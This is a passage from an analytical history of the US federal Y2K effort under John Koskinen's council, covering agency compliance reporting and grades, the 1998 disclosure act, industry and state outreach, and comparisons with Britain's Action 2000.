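Yardeni was right that the chair could not give orders, but some of the remedies he proposed did not require that power. He wanted companies to form cooperatives within and across industries, and to have legal protection if they shared information openly. The Council later set up more than 25 sector working groups, and in October 1998 Congress passed a law Koskinen had lobbied for, which gave companies limited protection when they shared Y2K information. Letting the chair give companies orders would have required a new law and people to enforce it, and less than 22 months remained when Koskinen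 took office. It might also have made companies more guarded with the officials who needed their information.

His complaint about urgency holds up better. The full Council first met on 16 April 1998, when a tenth of the time between Clinton's order and the end of 1999 had passed. The list of high-impact programs followed almost a year later. The order let the chair oversee agencies and call on their staff, so a larger team could have drawn up that list in 1998 without any new power over business. The Council's slowness in setting priorities was a more serious weakness than its lack of legal authority.

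In *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity* (Lee, 2010), Koskinen defended the approach by saying that the government had acted as a "catalyst" and appealed to companies' self-interest. GAO's 2000 review also supports him, calling the Council the "linchpin" that connected the various Y2K efforts. But neither source is neutral, because Koskinen was describing his own work, while GAO had recommended working through industry sectors and was using the Council's success to argue for a permanent federal chief information officer.

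### The office and the person

Any chair would have had the rank, the quarterly report to the president, the right to ask agencies for help, and time for the job. Horn and Morella had wanted Vice President Al Gore to lead the effort, but Koskinen said it needed someone "focused on this issue only". GAO made the same argument in 2000, when it doubted that OMB officials with many other duties could lead federal computer policy. OMB's director disagreed and warned that a separate office would have to duplicate OMB's resources.

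Koskinen brought other advantages. A newcomer would have needed months to know the agencies as well as he did, and might have had less success with the independent regulators, who could have kept their distance. He also worked long hours. Nextgov's *Koskinen vs. Y2K* (1998) described days of back-to-back meetings that began at 8:30 a.m. and usually ended between 8 and 10 p.m. He received at least three invitations a day to speak to groups that mattered to the effort, and turned most down. Because its staff was so small, the Council could reach only as many people as he had time to see.

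The closest comparison is with Katzen, who also knew OMB and the agencies but had worked on Y2K only part-time and without a presidential order telling agency heads to make it their highest priority. Agencies moved faster after Koskinen took over, which suggests that full-time attention and the president's backing mattered more than experience at OMB. The comparison is weak, though, because by then the deadline was also closer and Congress was pressing harder.

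Congress later made part of the arrangement permanent. In 2002 it created an Office of Electronic Government, led by a presidential appointee. GAO considered that this largely met its call for a federal chief information officer. But Congress put the office inside OMB, where its head assists the budget director, whereas Koskinen had reported to the president.

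## How federal agencies were measured and pressed to fix their systems

Koskinen's office did not repair computers, so much of the pressure on federal agencies came through reporting. Agencies counted their mission-critical systems and told OMB every three months how many were compliant. OMB then ranked the agencies, and Horn gave them letter grades. The 24 largest agencies reported that their share of compliant systems rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999. These figures need checking because the agencies produced them and chose which systems to count.

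### One system in five phases

One of the systems on the list controlled the hydroelectric plant at Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona. The Interior Department, which owned it, was supposed to follow the five phases in the guide that GAO, Dodaro's agency, published in September 1997.

The first phase, awareness, concerned the department more than any one system. Interior had to show that its top managers understood the problem and supported the work. The evidence was a written strategy, a policy directive, a program manager with an office, and a named contact in each main area of work. Without top managers' support, technical staff might not get money or help from other parts of the department.

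For the assessment phase, the Interior Department had to list all its systems and link each to the work it supported. The entry for Glen Canyon had to show who owned the system, what language its programs used, which other systems it exchanged data with, and whether the original code was available. Officials then had to judge how much damage a failure would do, rank the system for repair, draw up test plans, and begin a contingency plan. According to OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998), the first repair estimates for Glen Canyon were much higher than Interior had expected, so the department planned to re-estimate the cost before making any repairs.

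Renovation meant changing, replacing or retiring a system. Programmers had to document each change, build any bridges and filters the system needed, and tell everyone who used its data about new date formats. OMB counted renovation as complete once programmers had made the changes, even if nobody had tested them.

In the validation phase, testers checked for dates the programmers had missed and errors the repairs had introduced. They tested single pieces of software first, then linked pieces, then the whole system, and finally ran the system with real operational data. GAO advised them to test on separate equipment so that a bad date could not corrupt the working system.

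In the last phase, implementation, the department began using the tested system, sometimes alongside the old one. It also needed a plan for restoring the system after a disaster, and procedures for when outside data was wrong or did not arrive. A repaired system counted as compliant only after this phase.

OMB's deadlines were September 1998 for renovation, January 1999 for validation and March 1999 for implementation. Interior expected to finish work at Glen Canyon before January 1999. In case it did not, the department had a plan to run the dams by hand. As part of that plan, it had obtained a waiver for ten power plant operators from the law limiting pay for returning retirees.

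### Reports, rankings and grades

The major agencies sent OMB their first quarterly reports on 15 May 1997. Each agency reported how many mission-critical systems it had, how many were compliant, and how many it was repairing, replacing or retiring. Agencies later also had to name any system more than two months behind schedule. OMB sent Congress a summary about a month after each round of reports.

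Agencies were progressing at such different speeds that OMB's second report sorted them into three tiers. It put four in Tier 1, for insufficient evidence of progress, 12 in Tier 2, for progress with concerns, and eight in Tier 3, for satisfactory progress. Agencies in Tiers 1 and 2 got closer supervision. In June 1998 OMB told them to report monthly against their own schedules. Koskinen was already joining the managers' meetings of the Tier 1 departments, and on 2 September Vice President Gore met the heads and senior officials of the Tier 1 agencies, according to OMB's *6th Quarterly Report* (1998).

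Some departments also used funding to press for repairs. The Energy Department would not release funds for other computer projects until program officials certified that their Y2K work was on track. Its environmental management program could not certify this because of trouble at the Savannah River nuclear site, so it did not get the money. In August 1998 the secretary of defense warned that, starting in October, he might also withhold funds from the owners of some late systems.

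Horn's report cards were easier for the public to follow. Government Executive (1998) reported that in March 1998 he gave the government a D-minus and forecast the share of its systems each agency would finish by the deadline. The Social Security Administration got an A and a forecast of 100 percent, while the Labor Department got an F and 26 percent. The Department of Veterans Affairs also got an A because Horn expected it to finish all 11 of its systems in time, although only two were compliant that May.

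Horn and OMB sometimes rated the same agency differently. Horn gave the Defense Department a failing grade in March 1998. Washington Technology's *Year 2000* (1999) lists six agencies in Tier 1, the lowest tier, of OMB's February report, and Defense is not among them. OMB moved Defense down to Tier 1 in its May report. That report also put NASA in the top tier, though Horn had given it a D in March.

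Jim Flyzik, a senior technology official at the Treasury, objected to the grades. He pointed out in Route Fifty's *Flyzik to Horn* (1998) that neither Congress nor OMB had previously asked for data on embedded systems or on systems outside the critical list. He also worried that repeated bad grades would frighten people about banks and air travel. Horn replied that agencies were at least as far behind on their other systems, so counting those would not improve the grades.

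The Energy Department later told GAO that the report cards got senior managers' attention and motivated them. GAO published this in a review addressed to Horn, but the department had little reason to flatter him because it had received a D-minus in March 1998.

The forecasts were too pessimistic. Horn expected 63 percent of systems to be ready by the deadline, but agencies reported that 92 percent were ready by the end of March 1999. The bad grades may have made agencies work faster. But OMB found that many agencies planned to finish a large number of systems in the month before their target date, so a forecast based on their early progress would have been too low anyway.

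The government's grades stayed poor for the rest of 1998. Horn said in Route Fifty's *Feds turn Y2K corner* (1999) that the government had earned an F and two Ds in the three quarters before his latest report card. In June 1999 it got a B-minus, which Dorobek and Tiboni describe in *Y2K grades rise, but some systems not ready* (1999) as its first above-average grade. It finished with a B-plus in November.

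### The Federal Aviation Administration's slow recovery

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was further behind than most agencies. In January 1998 GAO found that the FAA had no central management for its Y2K work, no complete list of critical systems, no overall repair strategy and no schedule. Two months later Horn gave the FAA's parent, the Transportation Department, an F and forecast that the department would finish only a third of its systems in time.

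The FAA then set up a strong Y2K office, as GAO had recommended. OMB was most worried about the HOST computers, which controllers relied on to guide aircraft between airports. The FAA ordered new ones, searched the old machines' built-in code for date faults, and tested whether setting their clocks back would keep them running.

Between May and August 1998, the FAA raised its share of renovated systems from 11 to 59 percent, but it had validated only 10 percent and implemented, or put back into use, only 3 percent. OMB noted that the FAA had reported some systems as fully renovated without completely checking their connections to other systems.

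Transportation was one of three agencies still in Tier 1 early in 1999, according to Route Fifty's *10 to miss Y2K deadline* (1999). By that September, GAO thought the FAA had made excellent progress. But when Horn issued his last grades in November, he said there was still work to do on air traffic control, while the FAA said all its systems were compliant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ready for Y2K, Lawmaker Says*.

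### Keeping and rehiring programmers

To speed up, agencies needed people who understood their old programs, and some had trouble finding or keeping them. From March 1998 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, let agencies bring back retired staff for Y2K work without the usual cut to their salary or military pension. It also encouraged agency heads to lift the limits on overtime, night and holiday pay for emergency repairs.

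Agencies could pay a group of employees who were likely to leave, such as programmers, up to 10 percent extra to stay, or up to 25 percent with the personnel office's approval. They could also, with approval, exclude essential Y2K staff from early-retirement programs.

The Treasury told GAO that staffing had been a major obstacle at the IRS and that the agency overcame it largely through these incentives. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare, hired retired federal employees who knew its systems. These accounts suggest the measures helped, but they come from the agencies themselves and don't show how much work would have gone undone without the extra staff.

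### Who chose the systems

OMB's reports, and press accounts of them, show a steady rise in compliance:

| Date of figures | Share compliant | Mission-critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | 7,649 |
| November 1997 | 27% | 8,589 |
| February 1998 | 35% | 7,850 |
| May 1998 | 40% | 7,336 |
| August 1998 | 50% | – |
| November 1998 | 61% | – |
| February 1999 | 79% | about 6,400 |
| End of March 1999 | 92% | 6,123 |
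| May 1999 | 93% | 6,190 |
| August 1999 | 97% | – |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | – |

The list of systems also grew at first, then shrank. It started at 7,649, according to Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997), and reached 8,589 in the third quarterly report, published by the White House. GCN's *OMB identifies must-run services* (1999) reported 6,123 systems at the end of March 1999. The February 1999 total is an estimate based on the 1,354 systems that OMB (1999) listed as not yet compliant.

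Yardeni had pointed out that agencies could improve their figures by dropping systems from the list. The Defense Department cut its list from 3,695 systems to 2,915 between August 1997 and February 1998. Government Executive found that the department had reclassified those 780 systems, and that civilian agencies had reclassified another 470. One of Horn's aides called this "a bit suspicious".

Some of the changes had innocent explanations. Kathleen Adams, who led the Year 2000 Committee, said that each agency defined "mission-critical" a little differently and that systems came and went all the time. The Defense Department's inspector general found the same inconsistency within that department. Six of its components had declared every system critical, while three had put less than 10 percent of theirs in that category. Cutting the list also did not always improve an agency's reported compliance.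 When the Department of Health and Human Services took systems off its list, its compliance percentage fell.

The Council's spokesman, Jack Gribben, later acknowledged that the list had shrunk but said this did not diminish the agencies' real progress. Matt Ryan, a House aide, replied that some reclassification was to be expected but that there was also a sense of "gaming". Both comments come from a press report reposted by the Co-Intelligence Institute.

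Most of the rise in the reported compliance rate came from systems that agencies had newly declared compliant, though shortening the list also raised it. The 2,296 systems that were compliant in November 1997 would have made up less than 38 percent of the shorter March 1999 list. In March 1999, agencies reported that about 5,600 systems were compliant, or 92 percent of that list. The same 5,600 systems equal only about 66 percent of the November 1997 list. The real share of that earlier list was probably higher, because agencies had retired some of the systems no longer listed and may have repaired others.

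In some quarters, much of the rise in the compliance rate came from a shorter list of systems. Between February and May 1998 the rate rose from 35 to 40 percent, but the number of compliant systems grew by only about 165. If the total number of systems had stayed at February's level, the May rate would have been 37 percent.

In December 1999, OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* gave the May 1997 total as "more than 6,000" systems. This was accurate, since the total had been 7,649, but readers could not tell from it that the list had changed.

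The percentages were also a poor way to compare agencies, because there was no standard size for a "system". In May 1998 the Department of Veterans Affairs counted 11 and the Agriculture Department 1,080. The Agency for International Development went from 29 to 86 percent compliant in one quarter of 1999, according to Government Executive's *Horn* (1999). If the agency still had the seven systems it had counted the year before, that was an increase from two compliant systems to six.

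Systems outside the list did not affect the headline figure. The Education Department had 14 mission-critical systems in May 1998 but tracked another 168 that it called "mission-important" or "mission-supportive". By August it had finished 130 of the 168.

### What the checks found

By May 1998 every large agency had a program of independent checks by contractors, inspectors general or its own reviewers. OMB reported that these checks had already exposed systems that agencies wrongly believed were compliant. It did not say how many, so the finding does not show how inaccurate the early reports were.

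Some central offices had too few people to check much of the work themselves. In mid-1998 the Navy's chief information officer had five full-time employees to oversee work on more than 2,000 systems and 300,000 personal computers and servers, according to Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says* (1998). The Navy had expected to finish assessing its systems in June 1997 but took until December.

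GAO found that the Council also had too little information about replacement systems. In May 1998, agencies planned to replace 1,020 of their mission-critical systems instead of repairing them. An agency could be relying on a new system that might arrive late without its repair figures showing the risk.

The early percentages are best read as rough estimates. The December 1999 figure deserves more trust because auditors had spent longer checking the work and few serious federal failures followed in January 2000. But it covered only the systems that agencies had kept on their lists.

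### From systems to services

Even an accurate count of compliant systems could not show whether people would receive their benefits. As the March 1999 deadline passed, a House Y2K task force staff member told GCN that the government needed "a quantum shift from counting systems". OMB had just listed high-impact programs, including Medicare, food stamps and federal electric power, and its director, Jacob Lew, wanted agencies to test them from end to end by 30 September.

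Medicare, like disability benefits, could fail even if the federal agency's own systems were compliant. Doctors sent claims to private contractors, which processed them on Medicare's behalf. In August 1998 HCFA, the agency that ran Medicare, had renovated 56 percent of its own systems, but only 14 percent of the contractors' systems had been renovated. Doctors' offices could also send claims with wrong dates, and early in 2000 contractors received more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

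HCFA had limited legal power over the contractors, so it negotiated a contract change that made Y2K compliance a measure of their performance. It also contacted about 1.2 million doctors, hospitals and other providers directly, something it had never done before.

An end-to-end test follows a transaction through every system it needs. For its main missions, the Defense Department traced the path that information took and tested all the systems along it. It reported 31 major end-to-end tests and 36 exercises to see whether its forces could operate with dates in 2000. The Department of Housing and Urban Development ranked its data connections by risk, then tested the riskiest ones and all those with outside partners, using both current and future dates.

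In June 1999 OMB stopped ranking agencies because most had finished more than 90 percent of their systems, according to Nextgov's *OMB confident most fed systems ready for 2000* (1999). It then focused on the systems that were still late and on contingency plans. In the next quarterly report, about 97 percent of mission-critical systems were compliant, but only seven of the 43 high-impact programs had finished their Y2K work, Computerworld reported. States ran ten of these programs, so the federal agencies in charge could not complete the work alone. Medicaid, one of the ten, was not due to finish until the end of the year.

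Contingency plans were the remaining protection. OMB wanted agencies to plan for losing power, telephones or a supplier as well as for failures in their own computers, and it circulated the Social Security Administration's plan as a model. Some services could fall back on paper. New York, for example, already ran its food program for mothers and young children by hand and planned to continue until its new system was ready in August 2000.

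Medicare could not do the same. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that HCFA's programs handled too many transactions each day to process by hand. Medicare therefore depended far more on its end-to-end tests.

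## How industries, states and foreign governments were brought in

At an early meeting, the Council's members spent an afternoon working out which areas outside the federal government would cause the country serious problems if their computers failed. They began with electricity, telecommunications, finance and transport, and ended with 25 areas. According to Koskinen's account in Government Executive, the list also covered water treatment, chemical companies, drug makers, and state and local government. The Council could not order repairs in any of these areas, so it turned to organisations that companies already knew. Most areas had a national trade association, usually with an office in Washington.

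The federal agency closest to each sector led a working group for it. The Federal Reserve took finance, the Energy Department took electric utilities and the oil and gas industry, and the Transportation Department took airlines, railways and road vehicles. Agency staff met with industry associations, which passed advice on to their members and asked them how far their repairs had got, so the Council's small office could reach thousands of companies.

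Many associations hesitated. They told Koskinen that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but had never organised operations. He also had to persuade them that federal officials had come to help and would not tell them what to do.

Sources differ on the number of groups. Nextgov reported 34 in August 1998, but Janet Abrams, the Council's executive director, spoke of 25 that December, according to a summary of her talk in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion*. The higher figure may include subgroups, since the electricity group was part of a larger energy group. Abrams described three stages of work: raising awareness, assessing readiness, and planning for emergencies. With about a year left, the groups had spent most of their time on awareness and were only then assessing each industry's readiness.

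### Why companies kept quiet

Almost as soon as Koskinen started, representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries told him that their lawyers would not let them exchange Y2K information with competitors. If two telephone companies used the same switch, for example, and one found a date fault in it, a warning could save the other months of testing. The lawyers feared lawsuits from companies that relied on a mistaken warning. They also feared antitrust charges, because competitors are not supposed to make certain agreements with each other.

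The fear that sharing Y2K solutions with competitors would break antitrust law was partly misplaced. Clinton (1998) noted in *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* that the Justice Department had already said such sharing was legal. But the department's opinion could not stop a private company or a state from suing, so lawyers still had some reason for caution.

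Koskinen agreed to seek a law. He and Jacob Lew of OMB sent Congress a draft on 27 July 1998, according to Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*, and Bennett introduced a bill three days later. Koskinen told members that if they could do only one thing about Y2K, they should pass the bill. There was no time for the usual hearings and debate, so he needed unanimous consent in both chambers. One objection could have stopped the bill, and trial lawyers disliked any limit on liability, but nobody objected. The Senate passed it on 28 September and the House on 1 October, though Koskinen later remembered the House vote as being in the summer. Clinton signed the bill on 19 October.

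The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998) dealt with the companies' fears one at a time:

| What companies feared | What the act did | Where protection stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust charges for working with competitors | Exempted cooperation aimed solely at correcting or avoiding date failures, until 14 July 2001 | Boycotts, dividing up markets, and fixing prices or output |
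| Lawsuits over a statement that proved wrong | Required clear and convincing evidence that the statement mattered and that its maker had lied or been reckless | Securities filings, and sales offers or advertising to consumers |
| An admission of a fault turning up in court | Barred most use of a labelled "readiness disclosure" to prove that its contents were true | Bad faith or fraud, and claims that a company was going to break a contract |
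| Blame for passing on someone else's mistake | Protected people who warned that they had not checked the information, or who named its source | Knowing that the information was false, or meaning to deceive |
| Survey answers becoming public | Kept answers to specially designated federal requests confidential and out of civil lawsuits | Information that officials obtained separately through other legal powers |

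Suppose a manufacturer wrote to a power plant that its valve controllers would work in 2000, but the manufacturer's engineers had tested them carelessly and one failed. To win a suit over the letter, the plant's owner would have to show more than carelessness: that the manufacturer knew the statement was false, meant to deceive, or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The owner could still sue over the broken controller, because the act left most contract rights alone. The statement could also count towards a warranty if the manufacturer had made it as part of the original sale.

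The protection for passing on information let trade associations circulate members' test results without checking each one. Companies could also protect some statements made as far back as January 1996 by labelling them and notifying the recipients. The act also exempted the sector working groups from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules for outside groups that advise the government. In return, the Council had to publish the names of each group's members and of everyone who attended its meetings.

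The 1998 act did not require companies to disclose anything, and regulators kept their existing powers. For listed companies, the pressure to disclose came from the SEC. Its staff had issued bulletins explaining that existing disclosure rules applied to the Y2K problem, but the reports companies filed in March 1998 disappointed Bennett's banking subcommittee. Some left the subject out, on the grounds that it posed no material threat to their business. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the subcommittee called the SEC to a hearing that June, and the SEC then issued more guidance. Because the act did not protect securities filings from lawsuits under securities law, companies had to be as careful as before about what they told investors.

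FindLaw's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* predicted that the National Association of Manufacturers would lead a push in the next session of Congress to also limit the damages companies might face in Y2K lawsuits. In July 1999, Congress passed a second law, the Y2K Act, which covered lawsuits over the failures themselves. In most cases, the person suing first had to give notice and allow up to 90 days for a repair.

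Koskinen believed the 1998 act freed companies to tell each other what problems they were finding. It probably helped, but some companies were already sharing information. In September 1998, before either chamber of Congress had voted on the act, he praised the computer services company EDS for doing so, according to a list of press releases from the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) found that even after the act passed, most private organisations around the world kept their detailed databases from outsiders, for reasons that included liability.

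### Electric power

Electric power is an example of how a working group operated when the industry was already well organised. A date fault at one power company could affect other companies' customers, because most of North America shares three large grids, on which a disturbance can spread quickly. Staff in 136 "control areas" must keep power generation in balance with use, and they do this with computers that monitor generators, circuit breakers and protective relays. Many of these devices contain embedded chips, some with clocks that time control sequences or record when events occur.

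The Energy Department led the electricity group and asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to find out whether the industry was ready. NERC was a voluntary, non-profit body that set reliability standards for the grids. Through its ten regional councils, it reached nearly every organisation that generated or transmitted power on a large scale. NERC surveyed these "bulk power" organisations itself, while other associations surveyed investor-owned companies, city utilities, rural cooperatives and nuclear plants.

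According to NERC's figures, bulk power organisations had on average completed 28 percent of their remediation and testing in the third quarter of 1998 and 44 percent by November. They were further along in identifying what needed repair, having listed 96 percent of their systems and assessed 82 percent.

The industry aimed to be ready by June 1999. About 46 percent of the bulk power organisations expected to miss that target, including 16 percent that did not expect to finish until the last three months of the year. Some were waiting for suppliers to deliver equipment. Others were waiting for a plant's next scheduled maintenance to avoid an extra shutdown, which left little time to deal with anything that went wrong.

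The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, had planned to repair five fossil-fuel plants during maintenance shutdowns in November and December 1999. These plants supplied about 26 percent of its capacity. After GAO auditors raised the risk, the authority assessed the cost of rescheduling and moved three of the shutdowns to June, including those at the two plants with the largest capacity. The authority had reported its original plans in NERC's survey but changed them only after the auditors followed up.

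Nuclear plants had a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that could require them to provide information. In late 1998, 20 of 66 plants expected to miss the June target, and their trade association planned no specific action on them. The commission had audited 12 plants and was deciding whether to audit 32 more. It also required every plant to report its readiness by 1 July 1999 and promised to release each plant's results.

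Much less information came from the companies and city departments that delivered power to homes. About 73 percent of municipal distributors and 23 percent of cooperative distributors did not report their status, and a working grid did not guarantee power to the towns they served. NERC said that 98 percent of the industry was taking part in its assessment, but that did not mean anyone had figures for 98 percent of local suppliers. City and other publicly owned utilities held only 12 percent of the country's generating capacity but made up 2,014 of its roughly 3,200 utilities.

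GAO suggested that the Energy Department encourage state utility commissions to make suppliers publish their readiness, their likely and worst-case scenarios, and a version of their contingency plans. It also wanted late utilities to speed up. The department broadly agreed, but said it would probably not press organisations that had little work left.

NERC asked utilities to plan for losing 10 to 15 percent of generation, along with wired voice and data links and part of their computer control systems. In its credible worst case, the long-term loss of power plants, control centres and fuel could black out a whole area. These were assumptions for contingency planning, not forecasts. NERC also planned a drill focused on communications in April 1999 and a rehearsal of the rollover in September. It said it would monitor late facilities more closely and contact their chief executives.

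The test results were more reassuring than these plans. By the end of 1998 utilities had tested more than half of their mission-critical components, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest*. ESJ's *NERC Report Says Power Grid Safe from Y2K* (1999) reported that the expected faults were mostly wrong dates in logs and on screens. In August, NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999) announced that more than 99 percent of the critical parts of the American and Canadian power supply were ready. Fewer than 3 percent of mission-critical components had any date problem.

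These figures came from the industry, and GAO had not checked the earlier survey data, partly because it had limited access to company records. NERC's August report listed 251 organisations that met its standard, most of which ran high-voltage lines or supplied power to the grids. This was good evidence that the grids would work, because these were the organisations that could bring one down. It gave much less information about the local distributors that had not reported in 1998.

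### Hospitals and small businesses

American health care had no single organization connecting it the way NERC connected the grids. The American Hospital Association could survey hospitals, but thousands of doctors' offices bought and maintained their own computers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the association reported in March 1999 that most hospitals expected to be compliant by January 2000. The report gave the Council hospitals' expectations rather than test results.

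Hospitals could deal with medical devices more easily together, because many used the same models. In September 1998 the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Health and Human Services set up a clearinghouse for information on the devices. A hospital could then look up a device without waiting for its own engineers to test it.

Some Medicare providers did not act on HCFA's warnings, which shows how hard it was to reach everyone. According to GAO, the misdated Medicare claims that arrived early in 2000 came from 872 senders, and HCFA traced most of the claims to providers that had not upgraded their systems. This was a small number of senders for such a large programme, and the mistakes did little damage.

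Small businesses were even harder to reach, because many belonged to no national association. The Council's main effort was National Y2K Action Week, which it launched in October 1998 on the day Clinton signed the disclosure act. The Small Business Administration, the Commerce Department and other agencies held events at their field offices around the country. Clinton said more than 160 national organisations had agreed to promote the week. The act also created a national website to help small firms, consumers and local governments find information. None of these measures required businesses to report what they had done afterwards.

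Britain put more money into the same task and measured the results. According to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), more than a quarter of British businesses had taken no action when Prime Minister Tony Blair spoke about the problem at a Midland Bank conference. His government spent £26 million on Bug Busters, a training programme for small firms. Few signed up while there was a small charge, so the government made the courses free and eventually trained more than 44,000 people. By October 1999, 86 percent of small and medium-sized firms had finished their preparations or were on course to do so, compared with 99 percent of the 500 largest listed companies. The figures suggest that a well-funded campaign could reach small firms, but they do not show how many would have acted without one.

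### States and counties

Koskinen relied on embarrassment to get states to act. He held a meeting with the National Governors Association and invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator. Governors who already had a coordinator would learn who it was and perhaps pay more attention, while those without one would quickly have to appoint someone, because no state wanted its absence to show that it had no plan.

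Koskinen also told governors, mayors and company presidents that they did not need to understand the technology. They only had to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior staff meeting. The people responsible would then want to have progress to report. The mayor of Washington went further and asked Koskinen to attend his team's monthly meetings.

This approach worked best where there was one leader and everyone could see whether that leader had acted, and there were too many counties for that. Abrams said in December 1998 that some states were "in great shape" while others were behind, and that about half of the country's counties had no comprehensive Y2K plan. Counties run many services that people depend on in an emergency, so missing plans mattered even where the state was well prepared. The Council could not make counties write plans, though it held monthly conference calls with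 city representatives.

States had a stronger reason to cooperate on programs such as food stamps and Medicaid, which they ran with federal money. The federal departments in charge already worked with the state offices that ran these programs and could follow the repairs directly. The Council could offer little beyond advice and publicity for services that a state or county ran alone.

### The United Nations meetings

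Koskinen took the problem to the United Nations in spring 1998, but by summer he could see that the organisation would not take it on alone. With help from Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, he invited member countries to a meeting in December. He hoped about 30 would come, mainly developed countries. He remembers 100 attending, while the International Y2K Cooperation Center counted more than 120.

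Koskinen put together a committee of 12 Y2K leaders from around the world because he did not want the international work to look like an American project. Its members arranged meetings on each continent about the subjects that countries there requested. Most countries still had to persuade their own companies and agencies to make repairs, but they could now learn from others that had started earlier.

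The delegates in December saw the need for a central body to connect these efforts. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington in February 1999, with funding from the World Bank and in-kind help from several governments. It worked under UN auspices but was never officially part of the UN or the Bank, so it could approach governments with the backing of both without going through their slower formal procedures.

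The Center sent bulletins to more than 400 people in over 170 countries about every ten days. It counted 45 conferences in eight regions as part of its work. Neighbouring countries also met separately, and North American coordinators discussed cross-border problems in February 1999. In April, Koskinen told Asia-Pacific delegates by video link that they needed regional and global action plans, according to the U.S. Information Agency's *Koskinen Remarks to APEC Y2K Symposium* (1999).

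Countries at the December meeting insisted on meeting again to compare notes and discuss contingency plans. Delegations from 170 countries came to New York in June 1999. Koskinen calls the June meeting the largest the UN had held up to then, apart from those of the General Assembly.

Sharing results helped countries that had started late. The first engineers to check power plants and telephone systems for date faults did not know where to look, so they had to check everything. Later teams could go straight to the few kinds of equipment where others had found serious trouble. Late starters also had better software. Repairing business programs cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. These tools would have helped even without the meetings, so it is hard to say how much time the diplomacy saved.

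Companies provided most of the money. The Center estimated that the private sector spent $200 billion worldwide. Developing countries received a little over $100 million in direct aid for Y2K projects, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. This support helped governments that might otherwise have had to leave important systems unrepaired.

The Center also defended letting countries report on themselves. It found that national coordinators had almost always predicted the results better than outside experts had. When outsiders worried about supplies of Russian natural gas, for example, Finland's gas company said publicly that there was no cause for concern. The company depended entirely on Russian gas, so it had good reason to find out, and it was right. Coordinators also knew that everyone would soon be able to check their claims, which discouraged them from boasting. The Center was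 not a neutral judge, though, because it had worked with these coordinators for a year and let them review its final report before publication.

### Britain's independent checks

Britain also ended up with 25 sectors, but it asked them for more proof. The American list had come out of an afternoon's discussion, while the British government first hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to map how the country's essential services depended on each other. The firm identified 58 main processes and more than 1,000 smaller ones.

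Action 2000, a government-funded company, ran the National Infrastructure Programme. It appointed a "Responsible Body" for each sector, which had to commission an independent assessment, follow its progress and endorse the result. Ofwat, the water regulator, hired engineering consultants to assess the water companies. The consultants read the companies' documents, questioned staff, visited sites and watched tests. In October 1998 they rated the whole industry amber, and by June 1999 they had rated all of it blue, which meant no identified risk of serious disruption.

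Action 2000 published the ratings and made clear that it would name companies that fell behind. According to the UK Government, no organisation wanted to be the only one in its sector visibly behind. Koskinen had used the same pressure on governors, but in Britain outsiders had also examined the work.

In 1999 Britain's Audit Commission assessed every local council in England and ordered extra audits of 91 that seemed at risk or had not supplied enough information. In the United States, nobody ordered similar audits of the municipal power distributors that had not replied. The American disclosure act protected the confidentiality of companies' answers to some federal surveys. This may have encouraged more companies to reply, but it made it harder for customers to compare suppliers.

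The British system would have been hard to copy. Action 2000 cost the government £58 million, while Koskinen had expected to spend less than $2 million on the whole Council. The United States had far more utilities, many of them regulated by state commissions, so the Energy Department would have needed the states' help to act as Ofwat did. In Britain itself, some departments found the division of work between committees confusing, and Action 2000 sometimes clashed with ministries.

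The British results also call for caution. The government that praised the programme was the one that ran it, and it called its own assessment "probably the most rigorous anywhere in the world". Only 6 percent of local authorities had a blue rating in July 1999, but all had one by October. They may have finished much work in three months, or the assessors may have become easier to satisfy as the date approached. The comparison shows that the British government had better grounds for what it told the public, but it cannot show that independent checks prevented failures, since neither country had widespread failures in January 2000.

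Bennett also wanted the American Council to have real power and accountability, and supported legislation to write it into law, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. More authority would have helped most with the organisations the Council knew least about. The large power companies, banks and telephone networks had strong associations or regulators, depended on each other, and stood to lose a great deal from a failure, so they had reasons to cooperate without being ordered to. Small firms, counties and local utilities were easier to miss, and nobody had to tell the Council whether they were ready.

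Koskinen's last forecasts reflected this difference. He told a House hearing on 4 November 1999 that the power grids, telecommunications networks, financial systems and main transport systems would make a successful transition. But he warned that "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

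## Public progress reports and the fear of panic

The Council needed the owners of computer systems to worry enough to repair them, but a frightened public could do damage even if every computer worked. Banks usually keep only as much cash as they expect to need, so a branch could run out in a rush of withdrawals even if its computers had no date fault. Shoppers could also empty supermarkets, and nervous investors could drive down the share prices of companies that had finished their repairs. Koskinen told a House hearing in January 1999 that public overreaction was in some ways the greatest challenge, and he repeated the point that November.

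If he had kept quiet to avoid panic, owners would have had less reason to act. According to GAO, the Council believed that people would respond sensibly if they had information they trusted. The Council therefore decided to work openly and quickly publish what it learned, including bad news.

### Admitting to 40 percent

Koskinen persuaded the sector working groups to issue public progress reports every quarter, starting in January 1999. The oil and gas industry, among others, feared that people would panic if it admitted to being only 40 percent finished. Koskinen says in Government Executive that he told them the opposite was true. He argued that people would believe the figure, because an industry that wanted to lie would claim to be done, and that they would also believe the same industry when it later reported that it had finished.

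His argument depended on the industry finishing. A company still at 60 percent in October would have given its customers a specific reason to worry, with little time left to reassure them.

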